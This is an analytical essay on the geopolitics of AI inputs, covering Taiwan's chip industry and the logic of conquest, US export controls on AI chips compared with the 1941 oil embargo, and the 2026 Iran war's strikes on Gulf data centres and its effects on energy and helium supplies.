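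The finest layers of advanced chips need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that can print with it. An ASML machine produces the light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser about 50,000 times a second. Mirrors guide the light to the wafer, because glass lenses would absorb it. ASML relies on two German firms, Trumpf for the laser and Zeiss for the optics, as Pham and Scholten (2026) note in *The Chain of Peace*.

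An AI processor also has to read data very quickly, so a factory mounts it beside stacks of fast memory on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. South Korean firms make most of the memory, and most of the packaging takes place in Taiwan.

*The Global Microchip Conflict* (Observer Research Foundation, 2026) attributes the concentration of chip production in Taiwan to the widening gap between the cost of designing chips and the cost of fabricating them. A leading fab costs around $20 billion, and few design firms could use its full capacity. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, made only chips designed by other firms, so competitors could share its fabs without helping a rival. The more wafers it processed, the faster it learned to avoid defects, which attracted more customers.

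The shares below come from IAPS's *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, except for design software, where the description follows Pham and Scholten.

| Step | Leading firms | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (United States) | 80–95% |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (United States), Siemens (Germany) | Nearly all |
| Fabrication of the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | About 90% |
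| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | All |

Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world's most contested resource*, also puts TSMC's share of advanced chips above 90 percent. Kumar says TSMC makes more than half of all the world's chips, which looks too high unless the figure covers only chips made under contract.

TSMC opened a fab in Arizona in late 2024 and was soon making chips there of the same generation as Nvidia's AI chips at the time. It has promised more than $100 billion for further fabs, packaging plants and a research centre. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, noted that chips made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging, and thought the United States was unlikely to become meaningfully independent of Taiwan before 2030. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chip manufacturing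 business by 2029. Sherry Hsiao doubts that the new plants will matter soon enough, partly because of shortages of labour and water (Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, September 2026). Nvidia's newest AI system relies on 150 partners in Taiwan, so moving the fabs would move only part of the industry.

### Does conquering an industrial economy pay?

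Political scientists were debating whether conquest pays before TSMC became a strategic concern. Liberman (1993), in *The Spoils of Conquest*, holds that a ruthless invader can exploit a modern industrial society by crushing opposition and forcing people to cooperate. His 1996 book, *Does Conquest Pay?*, supports this with five occupations, including Nazi rule in western Europe and the Soviet empire in eastern Europe. Modern workers live on wages and cannot retreat to a farm, so an occupier can make them choose between working and starving. Liberman estimates that an unwilling subject country is economically worth about half as much as a committed ally. *Vassals can be good for you*, a review in Times Higher Education, criticizes this measure of profit as too narrow.

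Liberman deliberately leaves out the cost of the war itself and of sanctions by other states. He accepts that conquest usually does not pay once these are included, as Brooks (1999) notes in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*.

Brooks has two objections to Liberman's evidence. First, Liberman could study only countries that an invader had managed to conquer, and a population that fights less hard before defeat will probably resist less afterwards. Nazi Germany found France fairly easy to exploit, but Britain might have been very different. Second, the Soviet empire, the only case after 1945, fits Liberman's argument badly. Brooks cites an estimate that the empire cost the Soviet Union up to 3 percent of its national output in 1980. Eastern Europe, which was supposed to be profitable, accounted for 64 percent of that spending, or up to about 1.9 percent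 of output.

Brooks also argues that changes in the richest economies have made them less worth conquering, even if nobody resists. Their wealth lies more in skilled people and less in land or stocks of goods. A captured machine may be of little use without the workers trained to run it. Investors will not risk money on new products under a ruler who can confiscate the profits. Firms also spread production over many countries, so an invader gets only part of it. Brooks does not think any one of these points is decisive, and he limits the argument to the most advanced economies.

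Even by Liberman's estimate, conquering Taiwan would bring China only a modest economic gain. Taiwan's economy is about a twentieth the size of China's, so if China could use half its value, Beijing's resources would grow by about 2.5 percent. The semiconductor industry produces roughly a fifth of Taiwan's output, according to the Stimson Center, an American think tank, and would account for about half a percentage point of that gain. A government that wanted the fabs would therefore be seeking their chips rather than their contribution to national income.

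### What an occupier of TSMC would lose

In 1942, Japan restarted captured oil fields in the Dutch East Indies within months, but a fab would be much harder to restart. Of the things a fab needs, engineers would be the easiest for a ruthless occupier to secure. According to Kumar, the United States has considered plans to evacuate TSMC's engineers during an invasion, but a fast-moving army could close the ports and airports first. Brooks accepts that such an invader might prevent most skilled people from leaving. It could then force them to work, though they probably wouldn't solve new problems with much enthusiasm.

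The need for foreign supplies is a bigger obstacle. ASML's technicians and spare parts keep the EUV machines running, and Japanese firms supply photoresist that lasts only months in storage. ASML can also reportedly switch its machines off remotely, and the Dutch government has simulated an invasion to assess the risk. Even if the shutdown failed or Chinese engineers found a way round it, the machines would still need parts that only a few hostile countries make.

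The software is more exposed than the machines. When TSMC built a fab in Nanjing, in mainland China, it kept the most sensitive data on servers in Taiwan and sent it to the fab over an encrypted line, in a form that worked only once. This protects TSMC's methods from theft in Nanjing, but not from an army that captures the servers in Taiwan intact. Chip design software is easier to withhold because foreign companies license and update it.

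Nvidia, AMD and other foreign customers own the designs that fill TSMC's best fabs, and they would also stop sending new ones. Chinese design firms such as Huawei could use some of the capacity, but the fabs could not run for long without parts and chemicals.

After a Chinese invasion, TSMC's most advanced lines would probably stop within months, perhaps at once. Mark Liu, then the company's chairman, said that "nobody can control TSMC by force". The older lines would be more useful to China, because Chinese firms already operate similar equipment. Engineers could also take apart an EUV machine to learn from it. China might gain years of technical knowledge but little immediate output.

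An occupier that could not run the fabs could still gain from taking them if it wanted to deny chips to other countries. The United States could also deny the chips to China. Kumar reports that an article in a US Army journal recommended bombing the fabs if China invaded, much as Britain sank the French fleet in 1940 to keep it from Germany.

### Whether the chips protect Taiwan

Craig Addison popularised the phrase "silicon shield" in a 2001 book, according to the Casimir Pulaski Foundation's *180 kilometers that shape the global economy*. The original idea was that China would not risk destroying chips it needed and the United States would defend chips it needed. The Stimson Center still thinks the chip industry makes an attack substantially riskier for Beijing, and its *All-In on AI* (2026) argues that cooperation on AI could strengthen the shield by giving Washington a greater interest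 in Taiwan's security.

Pham and Scholten think the whole network of suppliers, not TSMC alone, shields Taiwan from invasion. If TSMC could make chips with only Taiwanese inputs, China would have a good reason to invade. But they argue that an invasion makes no sense because ASML, the American software firms and the Japanese chemical companies would all cut off the captured fabs. Russia, by contrast, could expect to use the farmland and gas fields it took from Ukraine. The study behind their article, *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence*, compares how far international crises escalated and includes a case study of chips.

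This argument explains well why the fabs would be a poor prize, but it is less convincing as an explanation of peace, because China might attack for reasons unrelated to the fabs. Supply chains this concentrated are also recent and few, so past crises provide little evidence about them.

Pham and Scholten worry that American policy is weakening the deterrent. Export controls push China to replace foreign suppliers, and a China that no longer needed them would lose less by attacking. Pottinger, in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, instead considers having the United States and its allies restrict chipmaking tools further, to keep China dependent on imported chips for longer. Both proposals aim to keep China dependent, but they differ on whether restricting tools would delay or hasten Chinese self-sufficiency. Restrictions may well delay it for a few years and hasten it after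 that.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick think chips could tempt China to attack. The United States has already cut China off from the best Taiwanese chips, while American companies still get nearly all of theirs from the island. If Chinese leaders came to believe the United States was about to gain a decisive lead through AI, taking Taiwan would both advance unification and slow the Americans. The chance to slow them would shrink as the Arizona plants grew. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick stress that politics would still be Beijing's main consideration, and that Chinese leaders may think the talk of AGI is exaggerated.

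The temptation to attack depends partly on how quickly China could catch up. IAPS puts the American share of the world's AI supercomputing capacity at about 75 percent and China's at 15 percent. If an attack stopped all American growth and China's capacity kept growing by half each year, China would need four years to catch up. It would probably take longer, because the United States would still have fabs at home and a war would disrupt China's own production.

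The inequality for a declining state gives a rough idea of how likely Chinese leaders would have to think American AGI was for an attack to make sense. Suppose China has an even chance of winning a war over Taiwan today, and American AGI would cut that chance to 10 percent. If the war costs 0.05 and the following year has a weight of 0.9, attacking is the better choice when Chinese leaders see more than a 15 percent chance of American AGI within a year. If the war costs 0.3, the threshold rises to 44 percent, and if it costs 0.4 or more, no probability is high enough. A war between two nuclear powers could easily cost that much.

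Hsiao argues that AI has changed Taiwan's value much more for Washington than for Beijing. China wanted the island long before advanced language models, and Xi has tied his legacy to ruling it. She also notes that Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having advanced chips made in foreign fabs, including TSMC's. That would be an unlikely step for a government that wanted Taiwan for its fabs, because it would build an AI industry that did not need them.

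The proposed ban is good evidence that China does not plan to rely on captured fabs. But it would also make sense for a government that expected a war, because an industry that had already stopped using Taiwan's chips would suffer less if the fabs were destroyed. By Pham and Scholten's reasoning, the ban would make an attack somewhat more likely, whatever the ban's purpose.

Other writers reach conclusions close to Hsiao's for different reasons. A column in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth, because the United States wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist control decades before the island led in chips. The column dates this policy to 1945, although Truman ruled out military help in January 1950 and sent the navy only when the Korean War began that June. Taiwan News argues that China would lose most of its export income and imported supplies in a war anyway, so losing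 chips as well would probably not change the Communist Party's mind. Defense Priorities' *Semiconductors are not a reason to defend Taiwan* (2024) argues that Washington should not fight for the fabs.

The argument that chips matter little to China's wish for Taiwan is the strongest of these positions, because China's claim to the island is much older than the chip industry. But China's motives don't determine when it might act or how the United States would respond. The Baker Institute's *Silicon Hegemon* describes how China could try to gain control of Taiwan without a full-scale war, such as by surrounding the island with ships and aircraft or interfering with its cargo. The United States would then be the country at risk of losing an input that it can't replace, and a rival's navy would control the route. Kelanic expects great powers to take drastic measures over oil under these conditions.

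### American controls on chips for China

On 7 October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales to China of advanced AI chips, of products containing them, and of much of the equipment for making such chips. The rules also reached foreign goods made with American technology. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) describe the step as "an economic bomb". The declared aim was to keep advanced chips away from China's military and its surveillance systems. Later changes went in both directions:

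| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Wider limits on chips, which also apply to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms | Tighter |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences for chip sales to most of the world | Tighter, but never enforced |
| July 2025 | End of limits on chip design software | Looser |
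| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of some sales to China, including Nvidia's H200 | Looser |
| November 2026 | Limits on overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms | Tighter |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes these rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) describes the original measures and their first expansion, and a later rule extended the controls to memory. The bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* would also have controlled the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that framework.

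The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) was the biggest loosening. Its conditions cap sales of a chip to China at half of that chip's sales to customers in the United States. By June 2026 the government had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, which was no longer Nvidia's best chip.

Chinese firms could also rent American chips without importing them, by using data centres in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the US government confirmed that the 2023 rule still covered sales to Chinese firms' subsidiaries abroad (Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026)), but this did not stop Chinese firms from renting chips in data centres owned by other companies. One such company, Megaspeed of Singapore, is under investigation over whether some of its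 Nvidia chips went to China.

The November rule closes much of this gap. Exporters now need a licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre they know will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An H200 is rated at just under 16,000, so about 760 would reach the threshold, whereas companies train leading models on tens of thousands of chips or more. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

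The same rule requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. Its stated purpose is to keep Chinese firms from using American chips to train advanced models (Johnson 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

The government was divided over how far to go. The bureau's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

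### Chips and the oil embargo of 1941

People have compared chip controls with the oil embargo on Japan for years. The National Interest's *Could Donald Trump’s War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* raised the possibility of a similar path to war in 2020, when the target was one company, Huawei. The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* supported the 2022 controls but made the same comparison. Fortune (2023) quoted the investor Ray Dalio as saying that "chips is like oil back then".

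| | Japan and oil, 1941 | China and AI chips, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | 90% imported, three-quarters of that from the United States | High for the best chips, lower for others |
| Substitutes | None large enough without conquest | Chinese chips, licensed H200s, more efficient training methods |
| Speed | Almost complete within weeks | Steps over four years, some of them reversed |
| Stocks | Two years at most | Installed chips keep working but become outdated |
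| Use of conquest | Captured fields could replace the imports | Captured fabs would probably stop |
| American aim | Withdrawal from China and Indochina | A lasting lead in AI |

The best argument for the comparison is about relative power. An old chip loses much of its value if a rival has far more new ones, even though it is not used up like fuel. Suppose American capacity doubles each year while China's grows by half each year. The American advantage would grow from about five to one now to nearly nine to one after two years and twelve to one after three, even though China's own capacity would have more than tripled. If AI decides future wars, Chinese leaders could see this relative decline as no less real than the fall in Japan's oil stocks.

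As in 1941, the United States moved from limited restrictions to broader ones, and some officials wanted to go further than others. Washington already opposes China over Taiwan. The controls aim at a lasting American lead, so China, unlike Japan in 1941, has no obvious concession that would end them. Under Copeland's theory, this would be dangerous because it gives Beijing little reason to expect better trade later.

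The best case against the comparison is that none of this gives China a deadline like the one Japan's oil stocks set. China's armed forces can keep using every chip they have, and most weapons run on older chips that China can make itself. Hsiao notes that Chinese AI companies also appeared to narrow the gap with American models between May and September 2026, after nearly four years of controls. Pham and Scholten cite assessments that China will not have a working EUV machine before 2030, which is a long wait but still an alternative to war.

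War would also worsen China's chip shortage, because an attack on Taiwan would probably stop the fabs and end legal sales of American chips there, including the H200. Japan, by contrast, could hope to capture the oil it needed by going to war.

The Cold War may be a better parallel than 1941. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to communist countries through a committee known as CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that such controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement, and that the Soviet Union still obtained key technologies. Kumar (2026) argues in *The Endless Chip War* that denying the Soviets chips cost them the Cold War, though few historians would attribute the outcome to chips alone. In either case, the Soviet Union did not attack anyone to get chips. This is somewhat reassuring, but Soviet leaders never faced a neighbour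 that made most of the world's supply and that they claimed as their territory.

On this evidence, the situation bears little resemblance to 1941 in stocks, substitutes or the usefulness of conquest. The existing political conflict is a closer parallel, and the overall resemblance would become much stronger if Chinese leaders came to believe that a permanent military disadvantage was only a year or two away.

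### Evidence that would change this assessment

Japanese records from 1941 contain many estimates of when the fuel would run out. No comparable document or speech has come to light in which Chinese leaders set a time for action against Taiwan because of American progress in AI or a shortage of chips. American officials say Xi ordered the army to be ready to invade by 2027, but in 2020, two years before the chip controls, China had already made 2027 a target for modernising its armed forces.

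China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited the island, and in April 2023, after Taiwan's president met the next speaker in California. It held two more in 2024, one after the inauguration of a new Taiwanese president and one after a speech he gave. None of the four closely followed a chip rule. A large naval deployment in December 2024 came a week after new US limits on memory chips, but it also came just after Taiwan's president had stopped in Hawaii and Guam. The case that chip controls provoke China would be stronger if exercises began to follow new rules in months when little was happening in Taiwanese politics.

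The response to the November rule fits the older pattern so far. The rule took effect on the day of the Shenzhen summit. The Straits Times reported a slump in Chinese AI shares, but five days later China extended the suspension of its ban on gallium and germanium exports. The February deadline for existing data centres will be a harder test of that pattern.

A rise in tension around 2030 would be difficult to interpret because both theories predict more danger at about that time. China might by then be close to making its own advanced chips, which would weaken the shield, and the United States might be close to doing without Taiwan, so China would soon lose the chance to hurt it by cutting off Taiwan's chips. China's preparations would be better evidence than timing of which theory is right. To capture working fabs, it would train troops to take them intact and stockpile photoresist and machine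 parts beforehand, but it could deny chips to the United States just by blockading the ports.

The most informative sign for the United States would be whether its support for Taiwan falls as Arizona's chip output and packaging grow. Pham and Scholten expect it to. If American arms sales and promises stayed the same after the United States could make its own AI chips, that would show that Taiwan's chips had mattered less to Washington than Hsiao believes.

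## Electricity, helium and data centres

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5 percent of the total, and would use about 945 by 2030. These figures include ordinary computing such as email and video, but AI accounts for much of the growth. Data centres used 4.4 percent of electricity in the United States in 2023. *If Compute is the New Oil*, published by the American think tank CSIS shortly before the 2026 war in the Persian Gulf, cites a projection that this share would triple by 2028. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which made the 2023 estimate, projected between 6.7 and 12 percent, so tripling is about the top of that range.

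### Moving the computers to the power

Coal and oil come from particular places and often travel by ship, so an army can take the mines or wells and a navy can stop the cargo. Electricity can come from gas, coal, uranium, rivers, wind or sunlight, and nearly every country has at least one of these. It is also hard to send over long distances, and only about 3 percent of the world's electricity crosses a border, compared with about half of its crude oil. A government that wants more electricity builds power stations and transmission lines, and would gain little by seizing a neighbour's.

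Industries that need a lot of power have long moved to where it is cheap. Smelting a tonne of aluminium takes about 14 megawatt-hours, more than an American household uses in a year, so companies built smelters beside Canadian and Norwegian rivers and later near the gas fields of the Gulf. Computing is even easier to locate near cheap power, because only data has to be transported. Gas-fired power stations need roughly fifteen large tankers of liquefied gas to supply a one-gigawatt data centre for a year. A country with its own gas can burn it at home and sell the computing over fibre-optic cables. Governments therefore compete to host data centres more than to seize fuel for them.

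According to CSIS, American companies looked to the Gulf because permits and grid connections were slow at home, while Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had cheap energy, plenty of money and accommodating regulators. Both countries proposed "digital embassies", which would keep a foreign government's or company's data under its own country's law. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) reports that Microsoft committed $15.2 billion to the UAE and Amazon $5.3 billion to Saudi Arabia.

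The largest project is a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. Its first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, will cost $30 billion, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. Running at full power all year, the whole campus would use about 44 terawatt-hours, around a quarter of what the UAE generated in 2023. As a condition of receiving American chips, the United States required the Emirati company G42, which leads the project, and the Saudi company Humain to phase out equipment from China's Huawei.

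CSIS compares compute with oil. Both need huge upfront investment, both serve armies as well as civilians, and governments restrict trade in both. The main difference is that compute depends on chips, software, energy and data centres, so nobody can dominate it by holding one territory, but a rival can interfere at several points. The claim about territory is right for data centres, which stand in many countries, but less true of advanced chips, because so many of them come from Taiwan.

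CSIS warned that Iran and its allies, which had previously attacked pipelines and refineries, could attack data centres, their power supplies and the undersea cables that pass Yemen. In 2019, drone strikes on two plants in Saudi Arabia stopped nearly half of the country's oil production.

### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. On the afternoon of 1 March, objects struck a data centre in the UAE owned by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, and started a fire. Firefighters cut power to the building and its generators, according to a company notice quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*. AWS soon confirmed that drones had hit two of its sites in the UAE and that a nearby strike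 had damaged one in Bahrain (Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026)).

AWS divides each region into "availability zones", separate sites meant to fail independently, so that a customer with copies in two zones can survive the loss of one. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* reports that the strikes disabled two of the three UAE zones and impaired one in Bahrain. Basic services such as data storage failed, and banking apps stopped working across the region.

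A made-up example shows why the design was inadequate. Suppose three zones fail independently, each with a 1 percent chance in a given year. The chance of losing at least two in the same year is about 0.03 percent. Suppose there is also a 2 percent yearly chance of a war in which each zone has an even chance of being hit. The risk of war alone creates a 1 percent chance of losing two or more zones in a year, over thirty times the original risk.

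A second Bahrain zone failed in late March, according to *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice from the networking company Alkira that does not give the cause. Iran struck Bahrain again on 21 July, and its Revolutionary Guards said cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's main data hub there (TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026)). On 15 September AWS announced it could not restore data held only in its Bahrain region or in one of the three UAE zones. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss in Bahrain* adds that most customers had resumed work elsewhere from backups, and that AWS had not disclosed how much data was lost.

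American forces also attacked a data centre in Iran. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), a republished CNN article, reports that the two sides had attacked at least five data centres by early August. The title is a little misleading, because the Amazon regions opened in 2019 and 2022 to provide general cloud services. Missiles have not yet hit a campus full of chips for training AI, so the effects of such an attack are unknown.

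### Were AI inputs a cause or a target?

Iran described the strikes partly as retaliation. Kartashov (2026), in *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне* ("Iran strikes an Amazon data centre in Bahrain"), reports the Revolutionary Guards' statement that the July attack was a response to American strikes on construction sites and civilian areas. Williams (2026), in *An Amazon data center in Bahrain destroyed*, names the place struck as Darkhovin, where Iran has been building a nuclear power station. Iran also gave a military reason, saying that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. Early in the war, the Guards had published a list of 29 technology targets that included sites of Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir.

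The military reason for the strikes has some basis. Amazon shares a $9 billion US defence contract for cloud computing with Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Responsible Statecraft cites reports that American forces used Claude, an AI model that runs on Amazon's cloud, to assess intelligence and identify targets in Iran. But none of this shows that the buildings Iran hit did military work, and Amazon serves classified American customers from separate facilities in the United States.

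Responsible Statecraft argues that Washington turned the data centres into targets by tying them to its own side and using the same cloud for war. That probably affected which buildings Iran chose, since G42 was one of only two non-American firms on the target list. The argument explains less about why Iran attacked the Gulf states. Iran also hit refineries, airports and hotels, and the UAE reported shooting down more than 2,800 missiles and drones by 10 May. Data centres were only a few of its many targets, and Iran seems to have wanted to make the war expensive for America's partners.

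There is no sign that AI inputs helped cause the war. The first American and Israeli strikes targeted Iran's leaders, nuclear facilities and armed forces, and the dispute over its nuclear programme was about two decades older than the Abu Dhabi campus. AI inputs were only targets, like the Caucasus oil fields in the Second World War, which Germany had begun for other reasons. But Germany hoped to capture and use the oil fields, whereas neither side in this war tried to capture a data centre.

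### The Strait of Hormuz and the supply of helium

Iran did far more economic damage at sea. In March it closed the Strait of Hormuz. About 138 ships a day had used the strait, and roughly a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas had passed through it. Iran attacks ships that cross without its permission and calls this a defensive measure (Press TV's *Iran turns Strait of Hormuz into Washington’s biggest dilemma* (2026), from Iranian state media). The United States has blockaded Iranian ports since 13 April, apart from a pause between 18 June and 13 July.

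Some ships still pass through the strait. EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) implies about eight visible crossings a day in early December, but many ships switch off their tracking systems. ABC News' *Strait of Hormuz attacks have increased to highest level* (2026) describes small tankers sailing along the Omani coast and passing their oil to larger ones outside the strait. One estimate in Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026) put crude exports in early October about 40 percent below the pre-war level. Iran responded by attacking more ships. The International Maritime Organization had confirmed at least 150 incidents by 2 December, including 35 in October, the highest monthly total.

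More than 80 percent of the oil shipped through the Strait of Hormuz went to Asia. Six months into the war, Silver (2026) reported in *The Strait of Hormuz crisis threatened Asia's oil and gas lifeline* that stockpiles and extra production elsewhere had prevented the worst shortages, though several governments rationed fuel or banned its export. Japan, which had bought 90 percent of its crude from the Middle East, invested in Australian gas and, as in 1973, did not go to war. Silver warns that the stockpiles may not be available in another crisis.

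Gas was harder to reroute than oil, because the pipelines that bypass the strait carry only crude. This affects chipmaking as well as homes. Before the war, Taiwan generated nearly half of its electricity from imported gas, bought roughly a third of that gas from Qatar, and could store less than two weeks' supply. Taiwan can generate electricity in other ways, but it could not switch to them within two weeks.

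The war also threatened aluminium supplies. The Gulf states made about 8 percent of the world's aluminium before the war, using the same cheap power that attracted the data centres, and they shipped much of the metal through the strait. Data centres use aluminium in power cables and in the metal blocks that draw heat away from chips. If a smelter loses power, the metal hardens in the pots and a restart can take months.

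Helium affects chipmaking most directly. Gas companies separate it from natural gas, and fabs use it to cool wafers evenly and to find leaks in vacuum chambers. Qatar produced about a third of the world's helium and stopped in March after Iranian strikes, according to CBS News' *It's not just oil*. Jingyue Hsiao (2026) reports in *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* that nearly 88 percent of Taiwan's rare-gas imports came from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier. The category also includes gases such as neon, but Qatar sells helium.

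Chipmakers cannot stockpile helium as they might gallium, because liquid helium slowly boils away and lasts only about six weeks even in a well-insulated container. Fabs can turn to the United States, which produces more helium than Qatar did, and can capture and reuse part of what they consume. Because helium is such a small part of a chip's cost, they can also outbid most other buyers, which pushes the shortage onto users such as hospitals with MRI scanners. It is hard to tell how close any fab came to stopping, because chip companies rarely publish their gas stocks. In July, four months after Qatar's plants shut down, Hsiao still considered the outlook uncertain.

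### Fuel plants, power stations and data centres

Armies have bombed energy supplies for a long time, with very different results.

| Campaign | Damage | Effect on the fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Allied bombing of German synthetic-fuel plants, 1944 | Monthly output fell from 316,000 tons to 17,000 in four months | Aircraft and tanks ran short of fuel |
| Coalition bombing of Iraqi power stations, 1991 | Iraq lost most of its generating capacity | Army units had their own generators; water and sewage plants failed |
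| Russian strikes on Ukraine's power system since 2022 | By mid-2024 Ukraine had lost capacity equal to about half its peak winter demand | Long blackouts, but Ukraine kept fighting |
| Iranian strikes on Gulf data centres, 2026 | AWS could not restore its Bahrain region or one UAE zone | Banking and other services failed; American operations continued |

The attacks on German fuel worked because the armed forces used it every day and could not import enough to replace it. Bombing power stations hurt civilians more than soldiers. Data centres have so far been less useful military targets than fuel or power stations, because a customer with a backup can run the same software from another continent within hours.

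This could change if a few campuses came to hold a large share of the world's AI chips. Computing on that scale could not be moved elsewhere, and replacement chips would have to come from factories in Taiwan that already have more orders than they can fill. A thousand Iranian Shahed drones, at a typical estimate of $35,000 each, would cost an attacker $35 million, about a thousandth of the price of Stargate UAE.

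The Straits Times reports that the UAE will probably respond by spreading the campus over several sites, and may put some of them underground or inside mountains. Officials are also adding interceptors and jamming equipment. Spreading out the chips would make training the largest models less efficient. G42 says that work is progressing as planned, and attendees at a June forum were told that major companies would not abandon the Gulf (Combs (2026), in *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*). Insurers are more cautious, and some clients are reconsidering projects.

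### Holding an input hostage

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in the 1960s that the power to hurt someone is most useful for bargaining while the damage can still be avoided. A closed strait gives Iran leverage because Iran can offer to reopen it. Iran has already wrecked the data centres in Bahrain, so it can no longer offer to spare them. It may gain more from threatening Stargate UAE than from destroying it. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight" and a map of the site, which is near an air base that hosts American troops.

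Fearon's $100 example suggests that vulnerable inputs should make war less likely, but only if the governments that choose war suffer the damage. In that example, war is worth $30 to each side. If war did another $30 of damage to one side, it would be worth nothing to that side, which would then accept almost any settlement. If the same damage fell on countries with no say in the decision, the two governments would be no more willing to settle than before. In 2026 the United States and Israel chose to attack, while Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Asia's fuel importers suffered much of the harm. The Gulf states had privately raised concerns about the war, according to Responsible Statecraft.

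Hosting an input can therefore draw a country into a war it did not choose. A host may also expect more protection, since CSIS thought data centres would tie Washington more closely to the Gulf. But American protection did not keep the Amazon sites safe, and Iran also attacked neighbours without large AI projects. On 8 November it struck an Omani island whose radar overlooks the strait.

Hostages also make a war harder to end. Under the June memorandum the United States lifted its blockade and Iran was to reopen the strait, but the arrangement lasted less than four weeks. Each side gives up its main source of pressure when it complies, and cannot be sure the other will keep to the deal. Iran now demands that the United States meet seven conditions first, including an end to sanctions and a guarantee against further attacks. Dominican Republic Post's *Why are attacks intensifying in the Strait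 of Hormuz and what’s next?* (2026), a reposted Al Jazeera article, quotes the head of Iran's security council promising "No exceptions. No discounts." On 3 December Trump called the American blockade the best in naval history. Two days later, PBS News' *Iran says war with U.S. remains volatile* (2026) reported that the war had no end in sight.
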